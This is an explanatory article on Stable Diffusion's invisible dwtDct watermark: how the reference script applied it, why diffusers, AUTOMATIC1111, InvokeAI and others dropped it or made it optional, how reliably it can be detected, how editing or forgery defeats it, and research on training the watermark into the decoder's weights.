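# Stable Diffusion's invisible watermark and its absence from popular forks and web interfaces

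## How the watermark worked and where it sat in the code

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. When its developers published it in August 2022, they included a script that hid a short text in every picture it saved, so that software could later recognise the picture as machine-made. The script added the text with one function call after the model had generated the picture, and the model runs just as well without that call.

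CompVis, a computer-vision group at LMU Munich, released Stable Diffusion with the companies Runway and Stability AI. Earlier systems such as DALL-E and Midjourney ran only on their owners' servers, so users sent in a description (a *prompt*) and got a picture back. Stable Diffusion's developers let anyone download the model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. There are about 860 million of them in the part that builds the image and 123 million in the part that processes the prompt. The weights come as a file, and running the model takes a program that loads them and does the right arithmetic in the right order. The developers published *reference code*, scripts that show how to do this, but anyone who has the file for an *open-weight* model like this one can run it with their own code.

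The project's README, the introductory page of its code, describes the weights and the script separately. In the copy on the *Stable Diffusion* page of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code, users first download the weights and then point the script at them. The developers list two safeguards under the script: a checker that reduces explicit images and an invisible watermark "to help viewers identify the images as machine-generated". The entries for the weights mention watermarks only as something the developers screened out of the training pictures.

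Alongside this script, the developers also pointed to diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running such models, "which we expect to see more active community development". The README includes a short example that loads the same weights through diffusers and saves a picture, with no watermarking call. The developers had therefore put the watermark in the script they expected to see less development, and many of the tools that people went on to use left it out.

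### One image through the script

The script is called txt2img.py. A copy on Hugging Face is 353 lines long and differs from the original by offering one more sampling method. A reader can trace how the script processes an image by reading it from top to bottom.

The text encoder turns the prompt and an empty prompt into arrays of numbers. The picture starts as random noise, which the model removes over 50 steps. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the script steers the picture by the difference between them, multiplied by 7.5 unless the user sets another value. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the model works on a compressed version, the *latent*, of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers. The latent therefore has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 in the finished picture. The *latent decoder*, the last part of the model, then expands the latent into pixels.

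The script adds the watermark in ordinary image-handling code, after Stable Diffusion has generated the image. First, a separate model called the safety checker checks the image for explicit content. If it finds any, the script replaces the image with a stock picture from a file named rick.jpeg. The script then converts the result to whole-number pixel values and passes it to a function called put_watermark, which puts the colour channels in the order the watermarking library expects, calls the library and restores the original order. The next line saves the file.

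Because of the order of these steps, the stock picture goes through put_watermark like any other and gets the Stable Diffusion watermark, even though the model didn't make it. The watermark therefore shows only that an image passed through this function, although in normal use that also means the model made it. The script also saves a contact sheet with all the pictures of a run side by side. It builds the sheet from unwatermarked pictures kept in memory, then watermarks the sheet as a whole.

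When Esser, one of the model's developers, added the safety checker to the script in *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, the script still turned pixels into an image and saved it in a single statement, without a watermark. The later version splits that statement in two and adds the watermark in between. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) treats Stable Diffusion's watermark as one line of source code. It proposes retraining the latent decoder instead, so that the pixels it produces are already watermarked.

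*Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes *post-hoc* watermarks, which a program adds after the image is generated, from watermarks that form part of the generation process. It classifies dwtDct, the method CompVis chose for txt2img.py, as post-hoc. A post-hoc watermark can work well when one company runs the model, because every image has to pass through the company's code before it reaches the user. With an open-weight model, however, each user decides what code the image passes through.

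When Stability AI released the next generation in November 2022, it again included the watermark in the sampling script and offered the weights as a separate download, according to the release's README, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022). For inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), the company added the watermark to an existing demo from Runway. It noted that either demo "should work interchangeably" with the model files, so users could run the same weights with Runway's original demo, which did not add the watermark.

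### How dwtDct hides a bit

CompVis added the watermark with invisible-watermark, a small open-source library by the programmer Qingquan Wang. The library was still popular around the middle of 2026, when code.gouv.fr's *invisible watermark* page, part of a French government software catalogue, showed 225,036 downloads in a month, although the last release was almost three years old. The documentation for *invisible-watermark* (Wang, 2023) describes three methods and recommends only the default, dwtDct, for marking images as they are generated, because it is the fastest. On an ordinary processor, dwtDct takes about 70 milliseconds to mark a 600 × 600 image, while a more elaborate variant takes 185 milliseconds and a method based on a neural network takes a second.

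The name stands for two mathematical operations, the discrete wavelet transform and the discrete cosine transform. Each describes a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns rather than as a grid of pixels. The amount of each pattern is its *coefficient*. A small change to a coefficient spreads thinly over a patch of pixels, which makes it hard to see.

Going by Wang's description, the library embeds a message like this:

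1. It converts the picture from red, green and blue to a format with one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour (U and V). It writes only into U. Wang's reason is image quality, and people do notice small errors in colour less than small errors in brightness.
2. It applies the wavelet transform to U. This yields four layers, each half as wide and half as high as the picture: a coarse version of the channel and three layers of fine detail.
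3. It divides the values into small square blocks. The block is 4 by 4 in the settings that ISP RAS, a Russian research institute, uses to benchmark the library, as ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.invisible_watermark.wrapper* shows.
4. In each block it picks what Wang calls the "max non-trivial coefficient" of the cosine transform. That is the largest one, presumably leaving aside the coefficient that only holds the block's average.
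5. It adjusts this coefficient so that it stands for a 0 or a 1, with a strength setting of 36, and then reverses the transforms to get a picture again.

The adjustment is usually made by *quantisation*, which means allowing a number to take only certain values. With a step of 36, for example, the number line is divided into stretches of that length, and a coefficient of 100 lies in the one from 72 to 108. To write a 0, the encoder moves the coefficient to 81, a quarter of the way along the stretch. To write a 1, it moves the coefficient to 99, three quarters of the way along. The decoder doesn't need the original picture. It divides the coefficient by 36 and reads a remainder of less than half a step as 0 and more than half as 1, so 81 (remainder 9) gives 0 and 99 (remainder 27) gives 1. The bit flips only if later changes to the picture move the coefficient by more than 9. A larger step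 would allow for more damage but leave a more visible trace.

A reader can get the bit wrong even if nobody has altered the picture. Suppose the same block also has a coefficient of 95. When the writer lowers the 100 to 81 to record a 0, the 95 becomes the largest coefficient. A reader that looks for the largest coefficient then finds a remainder of 23 and reports a 1. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers adds further small errors. Wang warns that the library cannot guarantee a perfect reading of an unaltered image, and these problems are probably part of the reason.

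Repetition makes up for much of the error in reading individual bits. A 512 by 512 pixel image gives wavelet layers of 256 by 256, and each layer holds 64 × 64, or 4,096, blocks of 4 by 4. The version 1 message has 136 bits, so at one bit per block there is room for about 30 copies of each bit, and a decoder can take the majority value.

How much this helps depends heavily on how accurate the individual readings are. If errors in different blocks are independent and each block gives the right bit 80% of the time, a majority of 30 fails about twice in ten thousand, and all 136 bits come out right in about 97% of pictures. If each block is right 70% of the time, the majority fails for nearly 2% of the bits, and the complete message survives in only about one picture in ten. Real errors cluster (a plain sky spoils many blocks at once), so these figures don't predict actual failure rates. They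 show why a fairly small loss of accuracy can make a dependable message useless when every bit must be correct. This weakness is relevant to the measured effects of resizing, cropping and compression.

### The hidden messages

In version 1, the watermark's message, or *payload*, is the text "StableDiffusionV1", which takes 136 bits (17 characters of 8 bits each). It is the same in every picture and contains nothing about the user, the prompt or the date, so even a perfect reading identifies only the software.

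For version 2, Stability AI published a small test program, which Qodo's *Testing Image Watermark Detection Implementation in Stable Diffusion* reproduces. It uses dwtDct to read 136 bits, still the length of the version 1 text, and prints them as text, or prints "null" if they do not form valid text. The program does not compare the result with an expected message or measure how closely it matches, so the user has to judge whether a garbled word is the remains of a watermark.

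With Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model released in July 2023, Stability AI changed the watermark to a fixed 48-bit number, B3EC907BB19E in hexadecimal. Its programmers noted in the detection script, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, that they chose the number at random. The script counts how many of the 48 bits match and grades the result, which suits a noisy signal much better than decoding text. The shorter message and larger images also leave room for more copies of each bit. By the same arithmetic as before, a 1024 × 1024 image has 16,384 blocks, enough for about 340 copies.

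A program still added the watermark to finished images. Hugging Face's class for watermarking SDXL images rescales their values to the usual range of 0 to 255, has the library embed the number, and scales the values back. It returns images narrower than 256 pixels unmarked because the library does not handle very small images.

That class also appears to contain a mistake. The CompVis script reorders the colours from red-green-blue to blue-green-red before calling the library, but the class does not. The library would then treat red as blue when calculating the U channel, and put the mark in a different mixture of colours from the one a detector checks after opening the saved file normally. A program can therefore watermark every image and still produce pictures in which the official detector has trouble finding the mark, with no difference visible to the eye.

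None of these versions uses a secret key. In a keyed watermark, the places or values that carry the message depend on a secret number, so someone without it cannot read the mark or forge a convincing one. Reading Stable Diffusion's mark requires only the name of the method and the length of the message, both of which are in the published scripts. One early user noticed the watermark in the script while trying out the model and mentioned it on Hacker News as a curiosity. Another user supposed that it was there to keep later models from training on their own output. A public mark is adequate for that purpose, since nobody is trying to deceive whoever reads it.

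The watermark is less useful as evidence about a disputed picture, because anyone who can read it can also add it to an image. Stability AI's detection script prints a warning about this on every run: "anybody may watermark any images, and could therefore claim it to be generated".

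## How forks and web interfaces lost the watermark

Most people ran Stable Diffusion through a *web UI*, a program that runs the model on the user's own machine and is controlled from a browser, or through one of the many programs built on diffusers, rather than through txt2img.py. Some developers started from a *fork*, a copy of the original project that they changed and maintained separately. Others wrote their own code around the weights. Either way, images carried the watermark only if someone had copied the step that added it or written a new one.

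An early fork that ran the model on Apple's M1 computers kept the original script and therefore the watermark. One user at the time was fairly sure that a few other forks had already turned it off. It is unconfirmed whether two other early forks, by the programmers hlky and basujindal, kept the watermark.

### diffusers left the step out

Hugging Face rewrote the generation process for diffusers as a set of *pipelines*, each of which runs every step from prompt to finished picture. Hugging Face's *Stable diffusion pipelines* documents the early ones, which generate a picture from text, alter an existing picture or fill in a missing part. All three use the same seven components, which include the safety checker but no watermarker. Hugging Face had apparently carried over only one of the two safeguards in the CompVis script.

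Users later disagreed about whether the older pipelines had a watermark. In the Hugging Face discussion *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, one user wrote that they did, but a different one, while another assumed that they had none. The list of components doesn't quite settle the question, because a pipeline could add a watermark without listing it as a component.

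A master's student in the same discussion gave better evidence. The student had used earlier versions of Stable Diffusion through diffusers without trouble, but got an error after switching to SDXL because the invisible-watermark library was missing. If the older pipelines had needed that library, the student would have gotten the error earlier. The pipelines for versions 1 and 2, which share the same code, therefore almost certainly never added a watermark. Programs built on them also lacked the watermark, without their developers having to decide to remove it.

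The evidence about ComfyUI, a web UI in which users connect processing steps into a diagram, is thinner. *Identifying Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 images from VAE artifacts*, a blog post written soon after SDXL 1.0 came out, reports that ComfyUI and AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, two of the most popular interfaces, do not include the watermark, and that most Stable Diffusion images in circulation lack it. The post cites no ComfyUI code and gives no count of images, so both claims rest on the author's familiarity with the tools.

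### AUTOMATIC1111's setting with nothing behind it

AUTOMATIC1111 is a programmer's pseudonym, and people also use it for the programmer's web UI. The settings page had a box labelled "Do not add watermark to images". It was unticked by default, so a user would naturally assume that the program watermarked every picture unless the box was ticked. Hovering over it displayed a warning that anyone who ticked it "may be behaving in an unethical manner".

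A contributor, space-nuko, then proposed deleting the setting. *Remove "do not add watermark to images" option* removes one line from each of three files: the setting, its warning, and the entry that made the installer fetch the invisible-watermark library. The project's owner, AUTOMATIC1111, accepted the pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) in *Merge pull request #8847 from space-nuko/remove-watermark-option*.

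Neither record has a date. The list of required libraries includes Gradio, the library behind the browser page, at version 3.16.2 in space-nuko's original change and version 3.27 in the merged one. Gradio 3.27 came out in April 2023, which fits a merge that spring.

None of the three deleted lines embeds a watermark. If other code had still checked the setting or called the library, deleting both would normally have broken the program. The setting had therefore probably stopped doing anything by then, and it is unclear whether it ever did. At least towards the end, the program displayed a warning about declining a watermark that it probably wasn't adding. Users who left the box empty for ethical reasons had good grounds to believe, probably wrongly, that their pictures were watermarked.

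### InvokeAI made it a choice

The developers of InvokeAI, another web UI, were more open about leaving out the watermark. InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, last updated in July 2023, states that the program does not watermark images by default. Users can turn on a mark that contains the text "InvokeAI". It uses dwtDct, like the original, but its eight letters take 64 bits instead of 136, so a detector looking for "StableDiffusionV1" would not recognise it. The mark identifies the program but not the model that made the picture.

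InvokeAI's developers encourage anyone who shares images online to turn the watermark on, because many researchers worry that machine-made pictures will contaminate the data used to train later models. But the developers note that the watermark makes files moderately larger and that some people have reported worse image quality.

The developer psychedelicious tried to make watermarking automatic in *feat: nsfw/watermark updates* by moving it into the part of InvokeAI that saves images, so that no workflow could miss it. But InvokeAI also saves intermediate images. Filling in part of a picture involved at least six saves: four for resizing, one after the latent decoder and one when the program pasted the new part back. Each save added a watermark and the next step worked on the slightly altered picture, so the final result differed markedly from what it would have been without watermarking.

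txt2img.py never had this difficulty because it ran a fixed sequence and marked each picture just before saving it. In a program where users arrange the steps themselves, the software can't easily tell which image is the finished one. psychedelicious dropped the approach and concluded that users must be able to control the watermark in the interface. A colleague, lstein, remarked that the feature had real uses even if people did not turn to it often.

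In March 2026, the watermark was still a separate, optional step in InvokeAI. That month, *Feature (frontend): Add invisible watermark decoder node* (lstein, 2026) proposed a step that reads the watermark and returns its text, or nothing if it finds no watermark. InvokeAI's earlier instructions had told users to read the watermark from the command line.

### SDXL and the red dots

Hugging Face reversed its earlier approach with SDXL by building the watermark into the new diffusers pipeline. The watermark was switched on, and at first there was no setting to turn it off. Users soon noticed it because it was visible in their images.

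The first complaints concerned version 0.9, which Stability AI had released for research. One user ran the prompt "a juicy burger with fries" twice from the same random noise, first with the normal pipeline and then with the watermark disabled. Nothing else changed, so any difference between the two pictures came from the watermark. The user zoomed in and found stray coloured pixels in the watermarked picture.

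Version 1.0 brought more complaints. In *Visible red dots all over the image*, yekta (2023) posted screenshots dated 27 July, the day after the release. yekta could see the dots from a normal distance without zooming in, and also found them in the example pictures in Hugging Face's documentation. They were so obvious that yekta took them for a bug. Another user replied that this was "a very aggressive watermark", but yekta still suspected an error and accepted the explanation only after reading about the subject. Someone else confirmed that removing the watermark also removed the dots. yekta considered the watermark's purpose meaningful and objected only to its appearance.

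The apparent colour mix-up in Hugging Face's watermarking class may explain why people saw red in their images. The library is supposed to change only the U channel and leave brightness unchanged. Raising U by one unit raises blue by about 2.03 and lowers green by about 0.395. Blue contributes roughly 11.4% of a pixel's brightness and green 58.7%, so the rise in blue adds about 0.23 to brightness and the drop in green subtracts about the same amount.

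If the class passes red to the library in place of blue, red rises by 2.03 instead. Red contributes about 29.9% of brightness, so this rise adds 0.61, and the pixel's net brightness increases by about 0.38. The watermark then produces reddish spots where U goes up and greenish ones where it goes down. It also changes brightness, which people notice most easily.

The colours in later complaints fit this. In *Red-Green dots appear on image*, a user found thousands of red and green blobs in pictures from a public demo of OpenDalle, a third-party model derived from SDXL. A second user attributed them to SDXL's standard watermark.

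Some users suspected that SDXL 1.0 had a second, hidden watermark because its latent decoder left green and violet stripes along edges. The version 0.9 decoder did not produce these stripes. *Identifying Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 images from VAE artifacts* describes a small neural network trained to recognise them. It correctly identified 187 of 200 SDXL pictures made with the new decoder and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 made with the old one. Stability AI had not said whether the stripes were deliberate. They came from the decoder's weights, so they appeared in any web UI that used that decoder, including those that left out the official watermark. Users could avoid them by loading the older decoder, which Stability AI also offered for download.

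### From always on to sometimes on

Hugging Face made the SDXL watermark optional in version 0.19.2 of diffusers. Its guide, *Stable Diffusion XL*, recommends installing the invisible-watermark library "to help identify images that are generated" and describes a setting that turns the watermark off. A Korean edition of its reference pages, *Stable diffusion XL*, suggests this setting for people who have other rules for generating or releasing images safely.

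By default, the pipeline adds the watermark only if the library is installed. Two people can therefore run the same program with the same weights, and only one of them will get watermarked pictures. The OpenDalle demo listed the library as a requirement, which would explain the dots in its pictures.

One participant in the SDXL discussion told the master's student that the watermark was "required by the license", without citing a clause. The claim is probably wrong for version 1.0. That version's licence lists banned uses, such as exploiting vulnerable groups, and the list does not mention watermarks. Hugging Face also seems to recommend the watermark rather than require it. The claim is harder to rule out for version 0.9, which had separate research terms.

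Another participant checked pictures from Spaces, the public demos hosted on Hugging Face, to see how common the watermark was. The user found no watermarked images and mentioned a Reddit thread that had reached the same conclusion. The check was informal, and the user didn't list the demos or say how many pictures they examined. Compression could already have destroyed some marks, and the OpenDalle demo appears to be a counterexample.

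The same user later found the mark in nearly all pictures made locally with diffusers but not in those from Hugging Face's hosted service, and suspected that this difference explained the result. If that is right, Hugging Face recommended the watermark in its library but left it out of pictures it generated on its own servers.

| Tool | Date | State of the watermark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
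| diffusers, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | From 2022 | Almost certainly never carried over | Component list from Hugging Face; a student's missing-library error |
| AUTOMATIC1111's web UI | Probably spring 2023 | Setting deleted, probably already without effect | Code change by space-nuko |
| InvokeAI | July 2023 | Off by default, with its own text | Documentation by InvokeAI |
| InvokeAI | March 2026 | Still an optional step | Proposal by lstein |
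| diffusers, SDXL | July 2023 | On, with no setting to turn it off | Complaints by yekta and others |
| diffusers, SDXL | From version 0.19.2 | On if an optional library is installed | Guide by Hugging Face |
| ComfyUI | 2023 | Reportedly absent | One blog post |
| Forks by hlky and basujindal | 2022 | Unconfirmed | None |

### Why so few tools kept it

The watermark is probably missing more often because developers rewrote the software than because they objected to watermarking. A new program built around the model weights needs the text encoder, the denoising steps and the decoder to produce a picture, but it doesn't need the watermark. Leaving it out causes no visible problem, so nobody reports it as a bug.

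The watermark caused real image quality problems, which users documented better than any other complaint. But the red dots date from July 2023, when diffusers had already gone without a watermark for about a year and AUTOMATIC1111 had already deleted its setting. The dots can explain why people turned off the SDXL watermark, but they explain little of what happened earlier.

One early user needed 14 seconds to generate a picture on an M1 Max laptop. Going by Wang's timings, the watermark would have added only about half a percent to that. The watermark's extra library was a bigger nuisance. It stopped the student's program from running, and both AUTOMATIC1111 and Hugging Face eventually dropped it as a requirement.

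Some users objected to the watermark itself. One compared it to the yellow dots that many laser printers hide on every page, and concluded that its purpose was to track people or to damage their pictures slightly. The watermark can't track anyone, because every user's pictures contain the same message. The same person argued that a games studio that reworks a generated picture owns the result and should be free to remove the mark. The student was training an image classifier on generated pictures and worried that a hidden pattern in them might distort what it learned. There is no sign that the developers of the major tools acted on any of these objections.

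The people who run these programs also gain little from the watermark. It helps anyone who later wants to know where a picture came from or keep it out of a training set. Users have to install an extra library and, with SDXL, may see red dots in their images. InvokeAI appealed to the common interest in clean training data but still left the watermark off by default.

Researchers used the episode as an example of how weak a post-hoc watermark is in open code. Fernandez and colleagues pointed out that Stable Diffusion's watermark can be removed by commenting out a single line, so that the computer skips it. This is true of the original script, and one user gave yekta much the same advice about diffusers. But it suggests a person who knows about the watermark and decides to remove it. People who generated pictures with the early diffusers pipelines had no line to comment out and may never have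 heard of the watermark.

### Newer models

It is unconfirmed whether current versions of ComfyUI add a watermark, or whether the reference code does for FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, which are open-weight image models released since 2024. SDXL is still in use, and Hugging Face still documents its pipeline in diffusers 0.38.0.

The diffusers library can add the watermark to images from models derived from SDXL, even if those models' developers never chose it. In *pink or green/orange dots in generated images*, a user of SDXL-Lightning, a faster version of SDXL, reported coloured dots after running the sample code for diffusers. Someone asked, "Is it from diffusers or ComfyUI?", and then suggested that the cause was the library's watermark rather than the model. The user checked the linked reports and agreed.

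## What the watermark could prove when it was present

An SDXL watermark detector extracts 48 bits from any image it can read, even a photo taken with a camera. Some of those bits will match Stability AI's payload by chance, so the detector needs a threshold for how many matches count as a watermark.

### Telling a watermark from luck

The usual rule treats the bits from an unmarked picture as 48 tosses of a fair coin. On average 24 will match, and about 97% of unmarked pictures will have between 17 and 31 matches. Fernandez and colleagues apply this rule to their 48-bit watermark and set the threshold at 41 matches, which keeps the *false positive rate*, the share of unmarked pictures that the detector flags, below one in a million.

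The exact rate is easy to work out. There are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible readings, and 87.8 million of them agree with the payload in at least 41 places:

P(at least 41 matches) = Σ C(48, k) / 2^48 for k = 41 to 48 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

Checking for the watermark would wrongly flag about 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures, or around 310 a day on a platform that checked a billion of them daily. The best detector Fernandez and colleagues knew of that doesn't need a watermark would wrongly flag 10 million a day and catch only half of the generated pictures.

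The calculation assumes that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the bits are independent. Both assumptions can fail on real pictures. When Fernandez and colleagues ran an early version of their own reader on unmarked pictures, one of the 48 bits came out as 1 about 95% of the time. After they corrected the reader's output, its false positive rate on 1.4 million ordinary photographs closely matched the theory.

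The dwtDct reader has no such correction, and it is probably biased towards 0. Any coefficient below 18 reads as 0, and in a patch of nearly even colour every coefficient is small, so a grey photograph could produce almost all zeros. The SDXL payload happens to be safe from this. It contains 27 ones and 21 zeros, so an all-zeros reading scores 21 and an all-ones reading scores 27, both far below 41. If Stability AI had picked a payload of mostly zeros, the same detector might have flagged many grey photographs.

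Stability AI ran a test on 10,000 images. According to its detection script, 0.02% of real images scored 34 or 35, and none scored higher. With fair coin flips, 0.24% would get those two scores and another 0.04% would score higher. Real images seem to reach high scores less often than the theory predicts, although 10,000 images are far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 10 million.

The longer message in version 1 could have tolerated more damage, because requiring 97 of its 136 bits to match (71%) gives about the same false positive rate as requiring 41 of 48 (85%). But the test program that Qodo reproduces prints text instead of counting matching bits, so it lacks this tolerance.

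### What users measured

One participant in *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images* read the watermark from SDXL pictures and posted the scores. Two of the scores are percentages, 85% and 56%, which correspond to about 41 and 27 of the 48 bits.

| Picture | Matching bits | Chance that an unmarked picture scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
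| Most pictures made locally, second report | 48 | 1 in 281 trillion |
| Example before JPEG compression | 41 (85%) | 3 in 10 million |
| The same example after JPEG compression | 27 (56%) | 24% |
| Some pictures made locally, first report | 27 | 24% |
| Nearly all pictures from the hosted service | 21 | 84% |

Only the first two rows are evidence of a watermark. The other scores are what one would expect from unmarked pictures. In the JPEG example, the picture just reached the threshold before compression and was indistinguishable from an unmarked picture afterward.

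The user's two reports don't agree. In the first, some of the ten unedited pictures generated from the prompt "photo of dog" matched in only 27 places. In the second, almost all of the five pictures made with the same model and prompt matched perfectly. The user didn't explain the difference. It may be chance, since each picture starts from different noise and some hold the watermark badly, or the code that read the bits may have changed between tests.

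Even the perfect scores describe a best case. The user tested the pictures straight from memory, before saving them in any format, and gave the decoder their colours with red first. Hugging Face's class appears to embed the mark in that order by mistake. Stability AI's detector loads a saved file's colours with blue first, so it might have scored the same pictures lower.

Nearly all of the hosted service's five pictures scored exactly 21 matches, which random bits would do only 8% of the time. The decoder would give that score if it read every bit as zero. The score doesn't show whether the service never added the watermark, as the user suspected, or added it and then compressed the pictures before sending them.

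### Ordinary editing

Wang tested the library on one 1920×1080 picture with a 64-bit message. The frequency methods, which include dwtDct, passed the tests for JPEG compression, noise, brightness, overlay (something placed on top of the picture) and masking (part of it covered), but failed those for cropping, resizing to 50% and rotation by 30 degrees. Wang also warns that all the library's methods do badly on screenshots and on posters with a uniform background.

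Two research papers found the watermark much weaker. Fernandez and colleagues ran the same library on 5,000 generated pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, with 48-bit messages, and measured *bit accuracy*, the share of bits read back correctly. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), which proposes a rival method, compares 1,000 marked with 1,000 unmarked pictures over five runs. For each edit, it reports the AUC, the chance that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

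| Edit | Wang, one picture | Fernandez and colleagues, bit accuracy | *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not guaranteed | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| JPEG | Pass | 0.51, together with a crop and brightening | 0.49 at quality 25 |
| Noise | Pass | | 0.29 |
| Brightness | Pass | 0.51 when doubled | |
| Crop | Fail | 0.52 with a tenth of the picture left | 0.64 with rescaling |
| Rotation | Fail at 30° | | 0.60 at 75° |

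All three sources agree that the mark is fragile under changes such as cropping and rotation, because these move the blocks and the decoder has to know which block holds which bit. They disagree about JPEG compression, noise and brightness, and much of that disagreement probably comes from how severe each test was.

Wang's large picture and short message left room for about 506 copies of each bit, compared with 85 in the pictures that Fernandez and colleagues used. Wang doesn't give the strength of the JPEG compression, while *Tree-Ring Watermarks* uses severe compression, at quality 25. However, JPEG saves much of its space by storing colour more coarsely than brightness, and dwtDct writes only into a colour channel. The SDXL user's example had room for about 340 copies of each bit and still lost its mark to JPEG, at an unstated quality.

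Whether the watermark survives a brightness change depends heavily on the kind of change. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 81 stood for a 0 and 99 for a 1. Doubling every pixel value turns them into 162 and 198, which both leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 36, exactly on the line between 0 and 1. The doubling that Fernandez and colleagues tested is therefore almost bound to wipe out the message, because of how the watermark encodes bits. Wang appears to have tested a darkened picture. If Wang darkened it by subtracting the same amount from red, green and blue, the U channel would not have changed, because it depends on the difference between blue and overall brightness.

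A single picture also can't show how often a method fails. An average bit accuracy of 0.86 could mean that every picture loses a few bits, or that 72% of pictures read perfectly and 28% read no better than chance. The user's mixture of 48s and 27s looks more like the second case. So does the detection rate in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*. With a threshold loose enough to flag 1% of unmarked pictures, the detector found dwtDct in 62.4% of unedited marked pictures and, averaged over a set of edits, in 9.2%. It would find fewer still with a threshold that flags only 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures.

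### Passing a picture through another model

A generative model can also redraw a picture so that it looks nearly the same but loses most of the faint pixel changes that carry a watermark. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed 98% of RivaGAN watermarks this way. RivaGAN, the neural-network method in Wang's library, had survived the cropping test that dwtDct failed.

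Zhao and colleagues also proved a general limit for watermarks that change pixels only slightly. The smaller the change, the less a picture has to be altered to prevent any detector from reliably telling marked pictures from unmarked ones. The proof doesn't cover watermarks that alter what the picture shows, such as its composition. Tree-Ring, a watermark of this kind, held up better in their tests, but altering what the picture shows makes the watermark "somewhat 'visible'".

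Newer pixel-level watermarks have mixed results. In *Vanishing Watermarks*, Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three that are embedded by trained neural networks, StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE, on 500 photographs. All three were built to survive ordinary editing, and VINE was designed with generative editing in mind. After the photographs were edited with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovery rate was close to zero. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports that its watermark can still be read after regeneration, but Guo and colleagues did not test it.

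Guo and colleagues point out that a person who applies an AI filter to improve a picture may erase its watermark without knowing it had one. Stable Diffusion users often run a picture through the model several times to refine it, so a watermark from an early pass may not survive to the last one unless the software adds it again.

### Forged marks and missing marks

The false positive rate covers only accidental matches, not cases where someone adds the public payload on purpose. Adding it takes no skill, since Wang's documentation demonstrates the library on an ordinary image file. A politician who wanted to disown a genuine photograph could stamp a copy with the SDXL payload, and a detector would report 48 matches out of 48.

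An example with invented numbers shows how much forgery weakens the evidence. Suppose that 10% of Stable Diffusion pictures carry a readable mark, and that genuine photographs show it only by accident, in 3 cases out of 10 million. Finding the mark would then multiply the odds that a picture came from Stable Diffusion rather than a camera by more than 300,000. If someone had stamped the mark on just 1% of the genuine photographs in dispute, it would multiply those odds by only 10. Nobody knows the real share of forgeries, but it is likely to be highest where someone gains by discrediting a photograph. A readable mark is therefore weak evidence in the cases where people would most want to rely on it, and better evidence when nobody had a reason to fake it.

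Even a genuine watermark reveals little about how much of a picture is machine-made. Stability AI's inpainting demo also watermarks its results, so a real photograph with one small corner filled in can carry the same watermark as a fully generated picture.

A missing mark is even weaker evidence, since most Stable Diffusion pictures apparently never had one. If 10% carry a readable mark, as assumed above, and a picture is initially as likely to have come from Stable Diffusion as from a camera, finding no mark lowers the probability of Stable Diffusion only from 50% to about 47%.

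### Keeping generated pictures out of training data

The watermark is more useful for filtering training data, which is why InvokeAI recommends it. A company that collects pictures to train a new model can discard any with a readable watermark. People who leave the watermark on are cooperating with this filtering, and few others have a reason to forge it, since a forged watermark would only keep a photograph out of a training set.

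False matches would do little harm here too, since a threshold of 41 matches would remove only about 1,600 photographs from a collection of five billion unmarked ones. The search would also take a modest amount of computing. Wang gives 60 milliseconds to read a 600 by 600 picture, so five billion pictures of that size would take one processor about nine and a half years, or a thousand processors three and a half days. The company would have to repeat the search for each message it wanted to find, because version 1, SDXL and InvokeAI all use different messages.

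The filter has to run before the company resizes the pictures for training, and it can't detect the watermark in pictures that a website has already shrunk or heavily compressed. It would remove some of the pictures that cooperative users generated but leave in the much larger number that never had a watermark.

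## Putting the watermark into the weights, and what the law expects

Every tool that runs Stable Diffusion has to load the model's weights, even if its developers rewrite everything else. Researchers have therefore tried *in-weights watermarks*, hidden signals that the model's parameters produce without a separate step. The stripes from SDXL's latent decoder arose this way, perhaps by accident. Stable Signature, a method by Fernandez and colleagues, creates such a pattern on purpose and makes it carry a message.

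### Training the decoder to sign its pictures

Fernandez and colleagues first train two neural networks together. One hides a random 48-bit message in a photograph. The other, the *extractor*, has to read the message from a cropped, compressed or otherwise edited copy. Once the messages survive these edits, the researchers discard the first network and keep the extractor.

They then choose one 48-bit signature and retrain a copy of the latent decoder to produce it. For each training photograph, they compress it into a latent and let both the original decoder and the copy turn that latent back into a picture. The extractor reads the copy's picture, and the training adjusts the copy to reduce a combined error:

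L = L_message + 0.2 × L_image

L_message grows as the extractor's output moves away from the signature. If a bit should be 1 and the extractor assigns that a 90% probability, the bit adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. At 50%, it adds about 0.7. L_image estimates how different the two decoders' pictures would look to a person. The factor of 0.2 balances the two terms. Raising it to 0.8 brought the pictures closer to the originals but lowered bit accuracy after heavy editing from 90% to 85%.

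The retraining uses fewer than 500 photographs and takes a minute on one graphics processor. After that, marking a picture takes no extra time, whereas dwtDct needed 0.14 seconds per picture in the same tests. The retrained decoder puts the watermark mainly in textured areas and barely changes plain backgrounds.

Fernandez and colleagues set a detection threshold that should flag only one in a billion unmarked pictures. They calculated this rate from the coin-toss rule because nobody could measure it directly.

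| Edit | Pictures detected | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.99 |
| Crop that leaves a tenth of the picture | 84% | 0.95 |
| Crop to half, brightening and JPEG compression | 65% | 0.92 |

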